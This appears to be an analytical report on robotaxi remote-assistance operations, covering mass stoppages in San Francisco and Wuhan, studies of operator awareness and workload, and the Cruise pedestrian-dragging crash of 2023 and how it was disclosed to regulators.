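Smith offered three other possible explanations before Waymo published its account. The cars may have lost their wireless connection or not followed the agents' advice, or the company may have managed the queue badly.

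The first possibility has some support, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A lost connection could explain why individual cars stopped, but Waymo describes requests that reached its agents and waited there. No public evidence confirms or excludes the second possibility. The third probably contributed. Smith has seen weak systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and he argues that they can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. Waymo later told city supervisors that it was creating a triage system to rank operational problems, which suggests that its existing one was inadequate.

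That statement came at a hearing on 2 March 2026, where Waymo apologized for the disruption. Its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, what the ratio of remote staff to vehicles was, or when the company would increase its capacity to respond.

State officials have asked more about preparation for the next event than about the causes of this one. In May 2026, California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) staff requested Waymo's procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions. On 14 August they approved the company's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the power cut, but the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rules the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe operation on the road.

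### Other mass stoppages

Cruise had a smaller standstill in San Francisco's North Beach district in August 2023, days after the CPUC approved its expansion to round-the-clock commercial service. The California Assembly Transportation Committee lists cars frozen at intersections among several disruptions that month. Cruise blamed wireless congestion from a music festival. If that was the cause, more agents would not have helped, because the requests and answers could not get through.

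A much larger stoppage began in Wuhan, China, at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, started halting in the middle of roads. The local fleet had more than 1,000 vehicles (Caixin Global, 2026), and at least 100 of them stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but CarExpert links at least three road accidents to the event.

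The police gave no cause beyond a suspected "system failure". Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered each car's "safe stop". Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger on an elevated road could not reach customer service and saw an in-car message about a network problem.

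Apollo Go did not get passengers out quickly, even if it met China's guideline of one remote operator for every three taxis. Each of the Wuhan cars had stopped, which would count as a safe state for a single vehicle, but a hundred of them stopping together on fast roads created a new hazard. Apollo Go suspended service in the city and then resumed it gradually, and China's industry ministry called for wider safety reviews.

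San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came for the fireworks. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars stuck near the Presidio. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, so Waymo was short of tow trucks and field crews as well as remote help. The mayor wrote to the state that manual controls meant for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, a local congressman proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews and intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

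### Four remedies and the risks they add

Waymo's main remedy after the power cut was to reduce confirmation requests. In the hypothetical surge, cutting requests by a little over half would achieve as much as adding 80 agents. But cars may then cross dark intersections with no human check, and a mistake in the software or in the marked area would affect every car there. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. How much the change reduces safety depends on how often agents used to correct the car. At a hypothetical rate of one correction per thousand requests, removing 7,000 checks would let seven bad decisions through. Waymo has not published the real rate.

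Reserve staff would preserve the check. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal safety regulator, calls for companies to have backup remote operations. Keeping 80 extra desks staffed around the clock would take about 336 employees, most of them idle on a normal day. On-call staff would be cheaper, but Waymo suspended its San Francisco service 55 minutes after the surge began, so they would have to be at work within minutes. They would also be out of practice, and rushed or inexperienced agents may approve crossings that they should refuse. A company might also see its reserve as a reason to run more cars, which would use up the spare capacity.

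Triage changes the order of the queue but doesn't add capacity. If operators answer a car blocking an ambulance sooner, a car parked at the curb waits longer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, built a language-model assistant that reads a compact description of each car's surroundings and planned path, then scores how urgently an operator should intervene, from 0 to 10. They trained and tested it on recorded human driving and artificially flawed plans, so its performance in a citywide stoppage is unknown.

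On their scale, a safe but inefficient plan scores 5 and an immediate danger scores 10. A car stopped at a dark traffic signal could easily be rated safe but inefficient even while a fire engine waits behind it. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the power cut, and pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. A system that scores each car separately can miss this. Triage therefore adds the risk that a wrong score will leave the car causing the most harm at the back of the queue.

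Suspending service removes the source of requests. At the request rate in the hypothetical surge, 70 agents could support about 280 cars, so a manager would have to take more than half of the 600 cars off the road. The manager has to give the order early, because cars still need to drop off their passengers and cross the same dark intersections on the way to a depot. In San Francisco, the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service.

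Waymo acted sooner in a storm on 18 November 2026. It tracked the forecast, reduced its fleet, and then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, but these were far fewer cars than in December.

Suspending service hurts people who need a ride during an emergency, and the harm grows as a city comes to rely on robotaxis. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. San Francisco's departments want the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. These exercises could help set in advance the point at which a manager must suspend service, so that the manager doesn't have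 to decide while passengers are on board and the queue is growing.

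## Experiments on remote operators: awareness, delay and workload

A queueing model represents each agent only by the number of seconds they take to answer. It assumes that the answers are correct and that agents work as well in the eighth hour of a shift as in the first. Psychologists and engineers have tested parts of these assumptions, mostly with volunteers who had never done the job.

### Joining a scene midway

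Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. This definition comes from a 1988 model by Endsley, whose original research involved military pilots.

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a truck in a narrow street. The remote agent has to see the truck and the man standing behind it, understand that the man is guiding the truck backward, and predict that the truck will soon need the space where the car is waiting. An agent who notices only a stationary truck may suggest a path around it that leads straight toward the man.

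A driver at the wheel watches a situation develop, but remote operators often start with no awareness of it, according to Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022). They also work from second-hand, degraded information, so they need to look at the scene longer. An agent who answers requests from a pool has to build a new process model in every session, though rewinding the video can help.

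Research on drivers who take over from automation in their own cars gives some idea of the time involved. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), the MITRE report that recommends treating remote assistance as safety-critical, cites a meta-analysis of 129 such studies. Take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or similar device added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers took longer in traffic and in complicated scenes.

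Those drivers were already in the car and could take the wheel before they fully understood the scene. An agent looking at an unfamiliar street on a screen probably needs longer than 2.72 seconds to understand it. Rudin and colleagues suggest timing agents the same way, from the first view of the scene to the first action, for different kinds of request.

### What to show the agent

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking set questions about it. This misses anything participants noticed but were not asked about. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore let people describe a scene in their own words.

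Researchers filmed a 32-minute drive in England and cut eight videos from it, covering motorways, other main roads, country roads and residential streets. Ten licensed drivers, recruited online, watched the videos without sound. After each one, they said aloud what was happening and what would happen next. In their descriptions, the drivers mixed understanding with prediction rather than completing one before starting the other. The study is useful for deciding what to ask in later tests, but with so few people and no score for correct answers, it does not show how quickly or how well people understand a remote scene.

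Half of the videos included a rear view in the top left corner, which the team expected to improve awareness. But a larger experiment in Mutzenich's thesis, with 96 participants and scored questions, found that people understood the scene less well when the rear view was present. The second picture may have drawn their attention away from the road ahead. A rear view can still help when a car is about to back up and may hit something behind it, so the result suggests showing it only when the agent's question calls for it.

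The thesis also compared a virtual reality headset with an ordinary screen. Fifty-two participants watched 360-degree driving videos and chose a response to each. They were faster and more accurate with the headset, so the display alone can affect how well people respond. The experiment was short, though, and a headset may be hard to wear for a whole shift.

These methods are difficult to use on agents at work. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that researchers cannot interrupt a remote driver with questions while the car is on a public road. They recommend eye tracking and ratings by observers instead. For closed tracks, where researchers can interrupt, they suggest asking about speed and the slope of the road, which a remote driver cannot feel.

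### Several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how people cope when several cars need help at the same time, and whether the form of control matters. The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. Each used a single monitor to guide simulated cars through roadworks on a fast three-lane road.

One to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through the roadworks. Depending on the trial, the participant chose from paths that the software suggested, placed points for the software to connect, or drew the whole path with the mouse. Each participant tried all 12 combinations of car count and method once, which made 30 requests per person. The simulated cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but they did not check whether a path led out of the roadworks.

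The table gives the average results. Participants rated their own workload on a 20-point scale. The steering figure is the sum of each car's deviations from the middle of its lane, averaged over the requests. Lower values are better for both.

| Condition | Workload | Straying from lane, per request |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 6.06 | 96 |
| Placing points | 7.95 | 132 |
| Drawing the path | 9.74 | 130 |
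| One request | 5.50 | 100 |
| Two requests | 7.77 | 117 |
| Three requests | 8.85 | 134 |
| Four requests | 9.54 | 125 |

A second request raised workload by more than two points and made steering about 17% worse for each car. As the number of requests grew, participants missed more of them and left cars waiting longer, especially when they had to draw the paths. They could guide only one car at a time, but a second was visible at the side of the screen, and they spent over a quarter of their viewing time on it when there was more than one request.

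In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, participants performed better and were more satisfied with one request than with two. On the satisfaction scale, where lower is better, one request scored −0.86 and two scored 0.47. Colley and colleagues nevertheless say that satisfaction was highest with two requests, and conclude that two may be ideal and that one to three may be manageable. The results instead favor giving an agent one request at a time, as Waymo's pool does.

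The advantage of choosing a suggested path is clearer, because it had the best results on workload, steering and usability. But it requires software that can find a good path. Colley and colleagues recommend this method as the default, with placed points as a fallback when the suggestions are poor.

The experiment was close to a best case because the participants were young and fresh, the road was fairly straight, and the simulated network had no delay. Each trial lasted two minutes, so the results cannot show how an agent performs after several hours. Trained agents might do better than these beginners, though, and real control rooms have more screens.

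### Watching cars and answering them

Handling two requests is a different task from watching two cars that may or may not need help. NC State's March 2026 news release, *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*, is mainly about watching. It describes a book chapter in which the psychologist Jing Feng and three co-authors say that operators get bored when nothing happens and overwhelmed when too much does, and that both slow their reactions in traffic.

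Feng says that remote operators can monitor two vehicles very well but do much worse with four. The release attributes this to "research" without naming a study, so readers cannot tell who took part or what they had to do. Feng also warns against giving one operator two vehicles that are close together, because the same event could affect both.

The chapter mainly proposes giving operators more information and having them monitor the vehicles more closely, so that they can anticipate a problem before the software requests help. Feng expects this to produce faster responses and fewer bad decisions, but the team has not yet tested it.

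Watching the cars continuously would require many more staff. By the earlier estimate, about 1,500 Waymo cars were on the road at a typical moment in February 2026. At two cars per person, Waymo would have needed 750 people to watch them, compared with the 70 agents it had on duty. Continuous watching would also make boredom worse on quiet nights.

Rudin and colleagues suggest monitoring cars only near places where they often get into difficulty. A company could keep a database of these places and prompt an agent to watch a car as it approaches one. The agent would then have some awareness of the scene before a request arrived. This would help only at places already known to be difficult, and the agent would be unavailable to other cars while watching.

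### Why 300 milliseconds matters to a remote driver

Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When the video lags, the driver responds to a position the car has already left, so the next steering correction may be too large or too late.

A remote driver's reaction time adds to the network delay. Cummings, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, note that people cannot reliably respond to new information in less than 200 to 500 milliseconds, even when paying full attention. With 300 milliseconds of network delay, the total is 500 to 800 milliseconds. In that time, a car travels about 2 to 4 metres at 10 mph and about 15 to 23 metres at 65 mph.

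Cummings and colleagues conclude that remote driving is probably safe only below 10 mph, for tasks such as pulling a car onto the shoulder. They base this on known limits of human reaction, not on a trial in which people drove cars with different delays. Tesla has set the same limit for its remote drivers.

In remote assistance, a person gives the car an instruction instead of making continuous corrections. In an example from the same study, a person tells a car to pull forward 5 feet and move 10 feet to the right at 5 mph, and the car does the steering. The team argues, correctly, that network delay does not affect whether the car can carry out such a command, but the maneuver may no longer be a good idea by the time the command arrives.

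In remote assistance, the important delay is the age of the agent's information when the car acts on the answer. An answer about a fallen tree may still be correct after half a minute, while one about a traffic light may be wrong after three seconds. Experiments should vary this age in whole seconds, for different kinds of question, and count how many answers are still correct when the car uses them.

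Experiments should also include moving cars. Rudin and colleagues report that developers have indicated their vehicles are at a complete stop when they request, receive and act on help. But Waymo describes cars that keep driving while a request is open. For fast roads, the MITRE team proposes that a car slow down gradually while it waits, and pull over if no answer comes in time. This avoids a sudden stop in traffic, but the remote agent has to understand a scene that is still changing.

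### Too much work and too little

Workload can also be too low. Cummings and colleagues use thresholds from earlier research. People who are busy more than 70% of the time tend to become overworked, and those busy less than 30% of the time tend to become bored and distracted. The earlier estimate for Cruise's agents, 30% to 80%, runs from the lower threshold to above the upper one.

The team, funded by the US Department of Transportation, simulated a dispatcher for a turnpike in North Carolina, who deals with crashes, message signs, cameras and paperwork. The team interviewed staff about how often each task came up and how long it took, and adjusted the model until dispatchers thought it matched their work. It then added three tasks that automated vehicles might bring: occasional remote control, talking to passengers, and checking on convoys of trucks. It ran 2,000 simulated eight-hour shifts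 for each version.

| Staffing | Time busy, normal day | Time busy, emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One dispatcher, present tasks | 76% | 76% |
| One dispatcher, with vehicle tasks | 82% | 84% |
| One dispatcher, vehicle tasks tripled | 93% | 97% |
| Two dispatchers sharing everything | 54% each | 56% each |
| Two dispatchers sharing, vehicle tasks tripled | 71% each | 82% each |
| Two with separate jobs: regular dispatcher | 76% | 76% |
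| Two with separate jobs: vehicle specialist | 15% | 20% |

If the second dispatcher is hired as a specialist, the first stays as busy as before and the second has far too little to do. Sharing the tasks puts both within the recommended workload range but increases the total work. On a normal day, dispatchers who share tasks are busy for a combined 108% of one person's shift, compared with 91% when their jobs are separate. The team attributes such extra work to time spent coordinating.

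The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the team guessed the task rates for automated vehicles and some numbers are hard to reconcile. The inputs include a 20-minute remote control task about every 100 minutes, which alone would fill 20% of the specialist's shift, yet the results show the specialist busy only 15% of the time. The text also states that an emergency clearly increases the present workload, but the results show no increase.

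The pattern is still relevant to robotaxi companies, although their agents do a different job. Agents kept in reserve for a power cut may be bored on most days and slow to notice a problem when requests surge. Giving them other work could keep them alert. Rudin and colleagues point to a hospital system at the University of California, Los Angeles, which trains a floating team of nurses to cover several departments. A robotaxi company could train its agents to answer several types of question and talk to riders.

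Remote operators need to be able to drop any side work easily. The MITRE report also cites an experiment in which a second task slowed people who were helping automated vehicles, and notes that awareness declined under a heavier mental load, even in routine work.

### Lessons from other control rooms

MITRE's team visited two automated vehicle operations centers and compared them with hospitals, aviation and space shuttle mission control. People in these fields have had decades to study staffing, but their lessons need some adjustment to apply to a pool of agents.

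Hospital studies have examined how nurses' workload affects patient survival. One, summarized by Rudin and colleagues, compared ratios of four to eight patients per nurse and found that eight cost the least but had the highest death rate. Another found that survival in intensive care fell sharply once a nurse's workload score passed a certain level. The second study is a more useful model for robotaxis because it measured the work involved as well as the number of patients. Just as one patient on a ventilator may need more care than three who are recovering, one car at a crash may need more help from a remote operator than thirty on clear roads.

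A nurse is responsible for particular patients throughout a shift, while a Waymo agent sees a car only when it requests help. A nurse with too many patients may miss a change in one of them, but the first effect of too many cars in a pool is longer waits, and perhaps hurried answers.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets each company propose its own ratio of commercial drones to pilots instead of fixing one for all companies. The company demonstrates the ratio in flight tests that cover distance, weather, route complexity and other conditions, and may operate at that ratio if nothing fails. California could ask robotaxi companies for a similar demonstration, which would meet the objection that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how much help each company's cars need.

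A useful test of this kind would include a burst of simultaneous requests, a partial loss of the network, and agents near the end of their shift. Waymo had enough staff to handle smaller outages before the San Francisco power cut, so it might well have passed a test conducted on ordinary days.

In an experiment with a simulated autopilot, pilots received either 6 or 10 minutes' warning that another aircraft was on a collision course. Both were enough to resolve every case, but the pilots preferred 10 minutes because they could spend up to 4 of them watching how the situation developed. However, when warnings come too early, more of them turn out to be unnecessary. Robotaxis have only seconds, so these times do not apply to them, but the trade-off does. A car that requests help sooner gives the agent more time to understand the scene, but it also sends more requests that it later resolves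 by itself.

The investigation of a Boeing 737 MAX crash in Indonesia found that alerts throughout the cockpit, combined with a lack of important information, added to the crew's workload and made it harder to work out what was wrong. For remote agents, the MITRE team recommends showing the essential information in one window, with a clear statement of the problem. Asking whether a lane is clear, for example, would be too ambiguous.

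Shift changes are another weak point. Shuttle controllers set aside an hour for each handover, and the incoming staff repeated what they had learned to the next level up so that others could catch mistakes. An agent in a pool has no particular car to hand over, but the next shift still needs to know about closed streets, bad weather and software changes.

### Yes-or-no answers

Much of an agent's work, such as confirming that a signal is dark, is simpler than drawing a path through roadworks. The mistaken answer about a school bus came during this simpler kind of work.

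The danger in such work is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Choosing from suggested paths gave the best results in the roadworks experiment, but Colley and colleagues always included at least one good path, and they acknowledge that real software may suggest bad ones. Participants never needed to reject every suggestion, so the experiment did not test whether they would.

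An agent's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. If one suggestion in a thousand is wrong, an agent who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time but catches no errors. The share of wrong suggestions that agents reject would reveal it. To measure that share, researchers would have to plant wrong suggestions among correct ones, but only rarely, because people who expect frequent errors look more carefully.

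They would also need trained agents working full shifts on the screens they normally use. Companies are in the best position to run this test. Waymo already scores its agents on correctness, so it could add recorded scenes with false suggestions to an agent's queue. The agent's answers would not go to a real car, and Waymo could publish how many of the false suggestions agents caught.

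## The Cruise pedestrian crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. It stopped, then pulled forward without waiting for a person's guidance and dragged her about 20 feet. Remote assistance agents in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving, but the managers handling the crisis did not learn of the dragging for about six hours. Feedback failed both between the car and its agents and between the agents and the rest of the company.

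### The evidence and who paid for it

Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from a document that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, which examines what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical annex on why the car behaved as it did. Cruise commissioned both, and General Motors was also Quinn Emanuel's client.

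Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. They left questions about the safety of Cruise's cars and operations to engineers. Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its work, and relied on data that Cruise supplied. Neither firm set out to judge whether Cruise had designed or run its remote assistance center well. In *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024), Koopman's first reaction was that remarkably little of the material concerned safety.

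Cruise also redacted much of the annex. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that even the number of cameras on the car is missing, and that Quinn Emanuel wrote almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with General Motors.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from the report and the annex and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out. He advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light, which would make the facts that count against Cruise the most reliable.

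### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car, with nobody on board, waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman entered the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver fled.

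The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet short of the point of contact. |
| −0.25 | The ADS starts to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the ADS classes the crash as a side impact. |
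| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car moves again, with the woman underneath. |
| Within 5 | Agents receive video and audio from the car. |
| 5.8 | The ADS detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. |

During the second movement the car reached 7.7 mph. The woman survived with severe injuries.

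### The car did not wait for an answer

Exponent found that the car moved a second time because it wrongly determined that it had hit her with its side rather than its front. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

The ADS located the impact using the last position its laser sensors had recorded for the pedestrian. By then the sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the ADS placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

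The map also mislabeled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so the ADS should have accepted its position. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the mistake about the impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the ADS did not classify them as part of a person. The car stopped because her body had disturbed a wheel's rotation.

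In STPA terms, the ADS commanded a pull-over in the wrong situation because its process model was wrong. The remote agents might have corrected that model. The car requested help, but it started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped.

More agents would not have prevented this, because even an agent with no other work would have had less than 1.83 seconds after the impact to see the video, understand it and reply. That is less than the average take-over time for drivers in their own cars. Cruise's claim that its agents answered 98% of sessions within 3 seconds may well have been true, but a 3-second response would have been too late.

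Koopman proposes that the car stay stopped after a collision until an agent has assessed the scene. On 2 October this would have added little delay, because agents connected within 5 seconds. One of them also saw the woman on the hood, information that the ADS lacked. For the rule to work, the car must stay stopped and block the lane even if every agent is busy or the network fails.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to criticism of its cars for obstructing traffic. Emergency responders had complained dozens of times, and the North Beach standstill had happened less than two months before the crash.

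This is Koopman's inference. In the unredacted text, Exponent explains the maneuver only as a way to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. That text does not show when Cruise designed the maneuver or whether complaints influenced the choice. Cruise did face pressure, but a brief wait after a collision need not conflict with keeping roads clear. California's later penalty for obstructing emergency responders, for example, applies only after 30 minutes.

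### Whether an agent could have stopped the car

The agents connected too late to prevent the second movement, which ended 8.8 seconds after the impact. Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 16 October that remote assistance was connected when the car moved, that the car had made the decision itself, and that agents gave input only after the final stop. Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, had written to colleagues on the morning after the crash that the car moved before the connection. Each account partly fits the timeline, because the car began moving before the agents connected and stopped afterward.

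Missy Cummings considers these seconds more important than Koopman does. In Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, a podcast interview from early 2025, she argues that remote centers lacked the technology to stop a bad situation once it began. A person supervising a robot normally has a red button that halts it, and she blames the lack of one for the woman's nearly dying. She also describes a Waymo car that circled a parking lot with a passenger inside while a remote worker said they could not stop it.

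Emergency crews at the scene told a Cruise agent, through the car's voice link, to disable the car and make sure it would not move. This suggests that agents could immobilize a stationary car, but the published documents do not establish whether agents could stop a moving one. Koopman writes that agents intervened only when a car requested help and did not continuously oversee its driving.

A stop button would probably have changed little that night. The ADS commanded a stop at 5.8 seconds, so an agent who connected at 5 seconds would have had 0.8 seconds to stop the car sooner. But Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet while searching for a place to pull over. Without the wheel mismatch, it might have dragged the woman another 80 feet, which would have taken about 7 seconds at 7.7 mph. A stop command could have prevented much of that dragging.

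Cummings and Koopman therefore recommend different protections. A stop button limits the harm from a wrong movement, but only if the connection works and the agent is paying attention. A rule that the car must wait prevents the movement, even when the connection fails. Koopman would also have kept safety drivers in Cruise's cars longer. He argues that a person on board could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before it hit the pedestrian.

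### What the agents knew and the managers did not

The second loop should have carried news of the crash from the remote assistance center to the managers in charge.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | The car sends a three-second video of the impact, and agents connect to it. |
| 9:31 pm | A bystander's call reaches emergency dispatchers. |
| 9:37 pm | Emergency crews ask an agent to keep the car still. |
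| 9:49 pm | Cruise's incident team rates the crash as minor. |
| 10:17 pm | Contractors at the scene find blood and skin on the road, some distance behind the car. |
| 11:31 pm | Cruise raises the rating to its most serious level. |
| 2:14 am | The full video, which shows the dragging, becomes available, but nobody receives a notice. |
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells the crisis team that the car drove on with the woman underneath. |
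| 6:28 am | The crisis team receives a link to the full video. |

Cruise interviewed its agents on 10 and 12 October. According to the interviewer's notes, one had seen the woman thrown onto the hood and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another had seen the car already pulling over. After Cruise laid off staff in December, Quinn Emanuel tried to question both agents, but one declined and the other did not respond.

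The notes show that agents saw the impact and the movement, but not that any of them realized at the time that the woman was still under the car. This supports a slightly weaker claim than Koopman's conclusion that the center seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately.

The agents clearly knew that the car had hit a person, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called emergency services. Quinn Emanuel was investigating a different question and may not have recorded a call, though Cruise had good reason to mention one. A bystander called within two minutes, so any failure by Cruise to call may not have delayed the rescue. On an empty street, such a failure could have delayed it, and Koopman recommends that agents alert emergency services whenever they suspect an injury.

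The rating of the crash as minor remains unexplained. When Cruise staff prepared to brief NHTSA the next morning, they planned to say that remote assistance had rated it a "minor collision", after which the car was designed to be able to pull over. But the car was moving again within 1.83 seconds, before any agent could have rated the crash, so the classification that triggered the movement must have come from software. If the incident team then relied on the same label, the software's mistake about a side impact may have misled the people who were supposed to correct it.

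Better information existed in several places. One contractor took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, including images of a trail of blood along the car's path. Someone told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures on the usual message channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures did not reach Cruise's incident database until 2:23 am.

Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened by looking at data from the remote assistance center. The center had held that data for hours, and Quinn Emanuel found no Cruise employee who had opened it before Wood.

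The crisis team had meanwhile stopped following its response plan, which one employee called "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined its online "war room", where discussion soon centered on news stories that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Managers could get the agents' information only if they thought to look for it. Koopman recommends a scripted handoff, in which the center tells the crisis team about any injury and logs what it has passed on.

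### How the omission reached the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video at the briefings and answer questions. Its representatives did not bring up the dragging themselves.

Wood played the video from home, and his internet connection failed in the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. In the last meeting, with San Francisco's police, fire and transit departments, the video played properly. The officials asked to see it again, then asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise staff said it had.

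NHTSA received the video file that afternoon, but the DMV did not get it until 13 October. The DMV maintains that Cruise showed it a video ending at the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the instructions required details of what happened after a crash. A paralegal prepared both reports with little oversight. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors intervened.

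Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise gave the complete video to one agency on the first day, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide it from another. But the lawyers heard only Cruise's side, and some employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

The evidence that Cruise misled the public is stronger. Its press staff told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so for hours after senior members of the team knew otherwise. Smith argues that this deception became intentional at some point.

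The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the car's behavior raised doubts about how Cruise's vehicles would respond to other incidents involving pedestrians, and because the company's omission had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to feeling deceived than to the crash itself.

The delay also affected safety directly, because Cruise's driverless cars kept running the same software on public roads for three more weeks. A regulator that believes a car stopped and stayed still has little reason to ask why the software would make it move after hitting someone.

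### What the recall changed

Cruise paused driverless service in all its cities and, on 2 November, filed a recall covering 950 vehicles. It said a fault in the collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision, and promised to install it before resuming driverless service.

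The update dealt with the ADS's unsafe command. The recall text that Quinn Emanuel reproduced does not cover whether a car must wait for an agent after a crash, whether an agent can stop a moving car, or who calls an ambulance. Recalls concern vehicle defects, so they are poorly suited to correcting faults in control-room procedures.

Quinn Emanuel's recommendations came closer to the second loop. The firm advised Cruise to question remote agents soon after a crash, collect eyewitness information from the scene, and consider employing trained investigators instead of using contractors. Cruise promised to act on all the recommendations. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business less than a year later, so there was little chance to test the changes in a large driverless service.

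### The defense, and Koopman's reply

The Nissan driver caused the first collision and fled, which is the starting point of Cruise's defense. In its January 2024 statement, Cruise wrote that its car then "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Smith, though very critical of Cruise, also objects to summaries of the crash that leave out the Nissan driver.

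Koopman accepts that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan, but argues that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to dangers that other people create. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the ADS predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The ADS also tracked the woman and the Nissan on converging paths, but did not account for a possible collision between them.

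Exponent's own figures cast doubt on the word "unavoidably". It calculated that the car would have missed the woman if the ADS had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the ADS had about 2.1 seconds to respond to the collision in the next lane by requesting braking. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and the unredacted text does not reconcile the two statements.

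The defense is weakest on the dragging, which began after the car had stopped, because Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's leaders also argued that the event was extremely rare. It was the company's first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. When the safety and engineering teams asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, Vogt called the crash an "edge case". He and West kept the fleet running, citing its overall safety record. Some employees described the sequence of collisions as an "insane hypothetical".

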